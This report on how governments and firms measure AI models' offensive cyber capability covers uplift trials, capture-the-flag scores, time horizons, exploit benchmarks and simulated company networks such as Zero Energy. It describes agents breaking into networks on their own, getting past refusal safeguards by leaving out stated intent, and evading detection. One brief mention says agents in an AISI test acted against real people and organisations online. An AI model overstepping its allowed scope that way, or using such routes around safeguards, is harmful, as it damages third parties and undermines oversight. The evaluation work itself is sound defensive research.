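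A strict threshold is sensible for establishing scientifically that AI gives uplift, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to take precautions because, like the Bonferroni correction, it can lead researchers to miss a real risk. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers report the effect's size and uncertainty, and consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect they could tolerate, then check whether the results rule out anything larger. If a government could tolerate AI making success at each task up to twice as likely, the laboratory trial wouldn't rule out an intolerable effect, because its interval extends to 2.62.

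None of the 33 guidelines specifically covers whether safeguards should be on or off, which is an important omission for trials about weapons. No one has yet shown that following the guidelines improves AI trials, as the document states. The guidelines also can't do much to reduce the cost of trials. They advise planning for about four times as many people if researchers want to know whether AI helps some groups more than others, which could mean thousands of participants for a laboratory trial.

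### Little comparable evidence on cyberattacks

All the trials in the table concern biology or weapons, but researchers have also run uplift trials in cybersecurity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes interviews by Paskov and colleagues with 16 people who had conducted uplift trials in fields including cybersecurity. However, comparable public evidence from cybersecurity trials appears scarce, and AISI's research agenda includes a cybersecurity uplift trial only as a plan.

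This is surprising in one way, because a cyber trial should be easier to run than a biology trial. Participants could attack an isolated copy of a real system, so the task could be closer to a real attack, and a computer could record success immediately. A novice might also make many attempts in a day, whereas participants in a biology trial must wait days for cells to grow.

Trials with people are less essential for cyberattacks, because a language model can type commands itself, whereas it can't handle a pipette without special equipment. Evaluators can give the model the tools and let it attempt the attack, which takes hours rather than months and needs no volunteers. This has become the main way governments test AI for hacking, although it doesn't measure how much a human attacker would gain from working with the model.

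## Single hacking tasks and the trend they show

A capture-the-flag task is the simplest hacking test for an AI agent. An evaluator builds a small computer system with a deliberate flaw and hides a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw can read it. If the agent submits the right text, it has almost certainly broken in. A computer can check the answer, so evaluators don't need experts to mark it and can run the same task many times.

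AISI calls its collection of these tasks "narrow" because each one tests particular skills in a self-contained set-up. The skills include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), breaking weak encryption and exploiting flaws in websites.

### How hard the tasks are

AISI grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. The full collection had 96 tasks in July 2026, but AISI uses a subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four levels in that subset:

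| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In April 2026 AISI said that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was succeeding on 71.4% of attempts at AISI's hardest tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 68.6%, Digital Today reports. The 2.8-point gap is too small to mean much, because even in a set of 30 tasks, solving one more would raise a score by 3.3 points.

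AISI believes these skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder. If so, a developer can't avoid them simply by not training its models to hack.

The AI security company Irregular tested the later GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of 22 single challenges at least once (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). That is an easier standard than an average success rate, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Irregular also set tasks on real software and hardware, where the model had to find flaws nobody had planted. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top tier, "Elite".

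Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. This may be chance, or it may mean that different tasks are difficult for models than for people. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. Models also fail at some things that people do quickly.

### The time horizon

Evaluators also measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which lets them summarise a model's ability as a length of time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran the models on all of them and fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

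**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H ÷ t)))**

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is 60 minutes and b is 0.7, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

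The horizon is about how long the task takes a person, so the model itself may need much more or much less time. AISI put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's and to the computing budget it allowed, 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

### How fast the horizon is growing

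In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

When AISI returned to the question in July, it gave each model 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the earlier budget. The trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper than with the smaller budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the larger budget also raised the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the collection took 12 hours as of May, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

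AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer doubling time. In December it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But it based that comment on a test in a simulated network rather than a new estimate of the horizon.

These doubling times imply very different rates of progress. A year's growth is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. For a model with a one-hour horizon today, that gives:

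| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |
| 2.94 months | 17 times | 17 hours | 290 hours |

The last row only illustrates what a trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling time would mean. AISI's July comparison covered a different set of models and didn't give a doubling time in months.

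The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust for the period it covers. When AISI left out any one model, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. But the human times for the longest tasks are unreliable, because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more and few people have been timed on them.

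Those six tasks are also now too easy. Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, even with the smaller budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. If a model never fails, the curve can't show where it would start to fail. The tasks therefore track progress well up to early 2026 but are a poor measure of its speed since then, so AISI needs longer ones.

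### Turning a known flaw into a working attack

Capture-the-flag tasks often use flaws invented for the purpose. Other tests use real flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, and the model must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. These tests measure a practical danger, because attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed it. If a model can write the exploit in hours, people have less time to update.

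ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The scoring recognises 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code and making the program crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the percentage of available achievements that a model collects across all 41 flaws, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model fully exploited half of them.

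CAISI also uses CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. In July 2026 it reported these scores, apparently using a subset of CTF-Archive called Diamond:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
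| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Not reported | 32% (estimated) |

GPT-5.5 did best on CTF-Archive but was well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so a model's rank depends on the test. CAISI combines results from several tests using item response theory, the method described earlier for biology questions. Each 400-point increase on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 10% chance to 53%.

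ExploitBench may also be getting too easy. Mathrubhumi (2026), citing the firm NeuralTrust AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. That account is second-hand, and evaluators run the test under different conditions, so the figure needs confirmation.

### Testing models without the developer's permission

Governments need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but not to test one whose parameters are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading it from the sharing site Hugging Face and running it on its own cloud servers. Z.ai couldn't refuse, limit the number of attempts or see what CAISI asked. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing scores Z.ai had published for two general tests. It released its assessment on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model came out.

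A government can also pay to use a closed model like any other customer, but it then gets the version with safeguards, and the developer can cut off its access. CAISI tested the capabilities of the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, disabled. It left in place any refusals built into the American and Chinese models.

If governments wait until a model is released to test it, a worrying result comes too late to stop the release. But they can still warn defenders, and they can publish more freely because they don't have to protect a partner's commercial secrets.

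CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since at least September 2025, when it reported on DeepSeek's models. It now classes two of that report's public cyber tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, as historical, but still uses their results to plot long-term trends. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier.

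GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals, presumably because their wording didn't suggest a crime. Attackers can get around a safeguard that responds mainly to stated intentions by leaving their intentions out of the request.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI issued their joint assessment on 23 July. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. These were ExploitBench and a simulated company network, on which Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the American models most capable at hacking, whose outer safeguards were off.

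Kimi K3 collected 32% of the achievements on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

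The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind at writing exploits, since the gap is far too large to be noise. It is weaker evidence about hacking in general, because the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, and all 41 flaws are in one piece of software. GLM-5.2's score also differs from the 21.4% that CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, so small differences between the two assessments aren't meaningful. The joint assessment doesn't name the leading American models, so outsiders can't easily work out how many months behind Kimi K3 was.

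### How far open-weight models lag

Evaluators estimate the lag by finding the earlier closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that on single tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

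The research organisation Epoch AI later assessed GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Epoch AI uses its own index, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Together, the two estimates suggest a lag of around half a year.

The gap looks much smaller in some commercial tests. In a test by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated networks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. But converting that eight-point difference into months would require knowing when closed models first reached 73%.

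In a test by the Israeli firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in made-up web applications, or about 13 of the 14 in each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that this beat all five closed models tested, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The best of them averaged 12. The closed models included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol but apparently not the strongest available, and their safeguards may have held them back. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DeepSeek's model compares with the strongest models, but it does show that a free model can be good enough for some useful hacking work.

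Open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind closed models and still fall further behind in ability. If horizons double every 8 months, a six-month lag means the best closed model's horizon is 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model's. If they double every 4.7 months, the same lag makes it 2.4 times as long.

During the lag, software companies and other defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws. The lag also limits how much time a government can gain by restricting a closed model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put the release of open-weight models of similar ability between August and November. On the July evidence, Kimi K3 had not reached that level. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, far below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether any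 later model has caught up.

A model's lower price may make up for a lower success rate, because an attacker can afford more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 but estimated only $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### What single tasks leave out

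Capture-the-flag tasks are easier than real attacks because the evaluator has already chosen the target and made sure it has a flaw. Real attackers have to find a promising target, and may spend days on a system that they can't break into. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can look for the weakest. If a model could break into only 1% of companies, an attacker who used it on 300 of them would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

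Most of these tasks have nobody watching for intruders, so an agent can try hundreds of things that would trigger alerts in a real company. Evaluators can test stealth separately, as Irregular does by including evasion among its single challenges. But an agent that can avoid detection when told to may not do so while working on another task.

The scores also don't measure how much a model would help a human attacker. A model that fails because of one wrong guess gets no credit, but a person might spot the mistake and finish the task in minutes.

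Finally, an attack on a company usually takes many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 independent steps, and only one try at each, would complete them all just 19% of the time. Agents can often retry, so the real figure could be much higher, but they also have to remember what they have found and keep to a plan. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks but not on simulated networks. AISI couldn't tell from GLM-5.2's progress on those networks whether it had reached a step that was too hard or had lost track of what it was doing during a long attack.

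## Simulated company networks

To test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the agent can attack without harming anyone. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges for its cyber tests, but it began building its own ranges because those challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025).

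### How a range works

The builders create virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real servers. They install software, set up user accounts and files, and connect the machines as a company might, for example by keeping the research department's computers separate from the rest. In AISI's earlier ranges, they also planted a chain of weaknesses, so that an attacker who exploited one could reach the next. SpecterOps, an American security company that sells ranges for testing AI, says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that it helped AISI design and build those earlier ranges.

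Evaluators give the agent a starting position, a goal and a token budget. The agent usually starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The evaluators then repeat the test from the beginning.

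Evaluators can score a run by whether the agent reached the goal or by how many steps it completed. When models usually fail, counting steps is more informative because it distinguishes an agent that gets most of the way from one that never leaves the first machine. But evaluators can count steps only if the network's builders planned the route in advance.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in nine groups, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

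In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on a typical run, because the three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. It averaged only about 18 steps in the other seven. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

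OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's April report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's May report, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The two reports may share some runs, so adding the results to get 5 of 20 could count some runs twice. A difference of one run also isn't a sign that the model improved. The May report also covered a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs.

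AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. An attacker has to get through office-style computers as well as the control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck on the office-style computers, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

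AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, so it started building harder ones.

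### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI describes as its hardest range to date, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate sections for general business, administration and research, each with its own system of accounts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

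The lack of a planted route makes the test more like a real attack, but it also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. It also had no planned list of steps to count. To succeed, a model had to supply the correct password hash for the main administrator account in the research section. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one would itself work as a credential.)

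The models started without login details and received no hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI kept the internet disconnected. This was an obvious precaution after agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations online in July, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI also separately monitored the agents in the simulation to keep them within the limits of the test.

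GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model, and exclude the five months of work on the range and anything a real attacker would spend on getting into a network.

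The models' methods also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about how the network behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make much progress by recognising a familiar weakness and applying a familiar method.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, five months after a model first finished The Last Ones. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote.

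The range is therefore already of limited use for comparing the best models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, and their results differ only in speed and cost. If each new range takes five months to build and the next model solves it on first use, AISI will know that the best models can pass its hardest test but not how far their abilities exceed it.

### What a few runs can establish

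Runs on a range are slow and fairly expensive, so evaluators seldom do more than a dozen per model. With so few runs, chance has a large effect on the results. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish exactly three of ten runs only 27% of the time. It would finish one or none 15% of the time, and five or more 15% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small numbers of runs, statisticians can calculate an "exact" interval directly from the probabilities of each possible outcome. If a model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs, the lower limit is the success rate at which 12 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

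**lower limit = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74**

The true rate could therefore be as low as about 74%. The same method gives these intervals for AISI's results:

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, April report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
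| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the first version, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally able, nine successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that the first had not, which is somewhat better evidence.

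The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy is very unlikely to be luck. If Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good, the chance that all three failures in 15 runs were Sol's would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three of those runs. But repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that fails 10 times out of 10 could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

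All these intervals describe what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same range again. They don't account for differences between networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy were all on a single network, so its interval of 74–100% doesn't mean it could break into at least 74% of well-defended companies. To estimate that share, AISI would need many different networks, even if it ran each model only once or twice on each.

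Repetition also can't correct a mistake in the range itself, and Zero Energy had one.

### The head start and the missing defences

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break into its outward-facing machines first. A network configuration error let them reach the internal systems directly, although they still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a "position of assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an intruder had already got in.

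Zero Energy is still a useful test of what a model can do once it has access to a network. Real attackers often get that access, for instance by deceiving an employee, and the earlier ranges also started from inside the network. But the test is much weaker evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 30% chance of getting through the outer machines and always succeeded after that, it would have solved the intended test in about 30% of runs. The true figure could be anywhere from very low to nearly 100%.

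The error matters because it removed a whole stage of the attack, and AISI wanted to know whether the models could defeat a network whose builders had tried to avoid such mistakes. It arguably made the test more realistic, since real networks are full of configuration mistakes, but that was not the kind of network AISI wanted to test.

The lack of human defenders is probably a more serious limit. The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI responded to signs of an intruder. In April, AISI had said it wanted to test models against active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy does not do this.

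Speed would matter a great deal if a security team were monitoring the network. Suppose the team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that took 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance of finishing before it was stopped, one that took 15.4 hours a 20% chance, and one that took 5.3 hours a 57% chance. Real teams vary enormously, and an agent trying to avoid detection might work more slowly. But on these figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter median time would make it more likely to succeed than GPT-6 Astra, even though their scores are identical.

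The best available evidence on avoiding detection comes from Irregular, which tested evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the evasion challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but its large advantage over Sol at breaking in doesn't appear to come with much advantage at staying hidden.

AISI also turned off several Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. This may have made the task easier, because it involved obtaining a login secret. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. That would be a serious lapse in a company with good security, though many real companies are further behind on updates.

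Other simplifications could make the test easier or harder than attacking a real company. The network was small and had no cloud services, whereas most organisations now depend on outside providers to manage their accounts and much else. Cloud services may have better security than a company could manage alone, but they also give an attacker more places to look. The network also had no real employees for the models to trick, and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a real company and are often the easiest to attack. The models only had to obtain an administrator's credential. This can give an intruder great power, but a criminal would still have to find and remove valuable data, or do whatever else the attack was for.

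Finally, AISI disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use them for an attack. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, with extra checks on anyone who wants wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Astra didn't refuse roughly one in twelve, an attack that lasts many hours involves a long series of requests, and the company's monitoring could catch any of them.

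### Why the models may be more capable than the test suggests

AISI believes that the models' true abilities probably exceed what it measured. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the models' new behaviour led it to this view. A model that can invent a method when the familiar ones fail may defeat defences that its testers haven't thought of trying.

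The perfect scores make this more convincing, because models that complete the whole test may be capable of more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so it probably could have attempted something harder. A person could also help, for example by stopping the agent when it wasted hours on a hopeless idea, though AISI didn't test this.

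Better software or a larger budget would make the models more capable than they were in AISI's test, but an alert security team would make a real company harder to attack than Zero Energy. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. For a company with similar defences that nobody monitors, AISI's result may well understate the danger once an intruder is inside. A company with a good security team can't infer much about its own risk from this result.

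### The NCSC's response

Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. He said the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. This possibility is the main reason to take the result seriously despite its limits, since attackers can choose companies without a capable security team.

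Attackers could also afford to fail often. If criminals already had a foothold in many companies and a model could complete the attack in 5% of them, each success would cost about $3,400 at $168 per attempt. The real figure might be higher, because a failing agent may use up its whole budget, but it would still be small compared with what a company might pay to get its systems back.

Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. At that pace, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and March, and GPT-6.2 Astra between about mid-March and mid-May. The forecast assumes that open-weight developers can match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier ones, and AISI has warned that its figures can't establish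 this.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix known flaws within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and practise isolating and restoring damaged systems. They should also protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups, and take old systems offline if they can't update or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but said it has become more urgent.

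The models broke into Zero Energy every time, even though it followed many recommended practices. This suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a well-designed network and automatic protection alone. But the range didn't test much of this advice. The models skipped the stage at which less exposure to the internet would have helped, the machines were missing recent updates, and nobody was watching the network. It is still unknown whether prompt updates and a good security team would have stopped the models, but both seem worth paying for even if AI never improves again, because they also work against human attackers.

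*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a partnership between the NCSC and AISI's parent department that is exploring how to use frontier models to defend British government systems. The partnership's work may show how models cope with large, untidy networks outside simulations, although finding a weakness with the owner's cooperation is easier than attacking a network whose owner is hostile.

### How far the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating

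*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical and that AISI said its results support this. AISI's support is useful because AISI doesn't sell the models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, so the Zero Energy results separated the models in the same way as OpenAI's ratings.

One of the two ways to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Zero Energy has little bearing on that, because AISI tested only one simulated company. The result is more relevant to the other way, which is to carry out a new kind of attack, but the evidence differs for each part of that definition:

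- **Only a broad goal.** The evidence is strong. AISI told the models what to obtain and nothing about how.
- **A new kind of attack.** The evidence is fairly good, because nobody had planted a route and the models worked out methods through their own experiments. How new those methods were is a matter for specialists' judgement.
- **Hardened targets.** The evidence is mixed. Zero Energy had stronger defences than many companies, but it lacked some standard protections and had no security team.
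- **From start to finish.** This is the weakest part, because the configuration error let the models skip the beginning.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. It judged that criminals using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and a network without a security team may not have met Irregular's standard. AISI's result is also newer.

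OpenAI's rating is therefore reasonable as a precaution, and the case for it is stronger than in August, when the company could say only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Zero Energy doesn't show that either model meets every part of the definition. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from starting positions inside and outside it. Starting outside would test the part of the definition where the evidence is now weakest.

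## Real attacks and intelligence assessments

AISI's tests measure what a model could do in an attack. Records of real attacks show how people have used the models available to them against organisations with staff, customers and sometimes a security team.

### Who can see an attack

Developers can read the requests that people send to their models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts were used to build attack tools such as malware, which was the most common use. This figure may not hold for all attackers who use AI, because the study covers only people Anthropic caught, and a filter that looks for malware will mostly catch people who ask for malware.

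Victims and the investigators they hire see the network traffic and the damage. They rarely see what the attacker asked an AI model to do, unless the attacker leaves records behind. Police can seize computers and question suspects, but this takes time. Intelligence agencies may learn of an attacker's plans from secret sources they can seldom reveal.

Developers and governments share information because each has only some of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic passed intelligence about them to authorities and other companies "where appropriate". The FBI also shares information with industry. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the FBI issued a notice about an AI hacking tool called ARTEX in November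 2026. The notice included technical traces for defenders to look for, and the FBI asked anyone who had encountered the tool for evidence.

This sharing depends on the developer seeing the attacker's requests and being willing to cooperate. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer sees the requests. A foreign company that hosts a model may see them but have no arrangement to share them with the investigating government.

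### How an intelligence assessment is worded

Governments also publish judgements about how they expect the threat to change. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. According to Tech Monitor, Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", but the published version does not include the secret evidence behind its judgements.

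The NCSC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, called the PHIA yardstick after the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Each term stands for a range, so that two readers don't take "likely" to mean different things. These are the ranges in the standard version of the yardstick, with examples from the 2025 assessment:

| Term | Chance | What the NCSC expected by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
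| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups get AI hacking tools |
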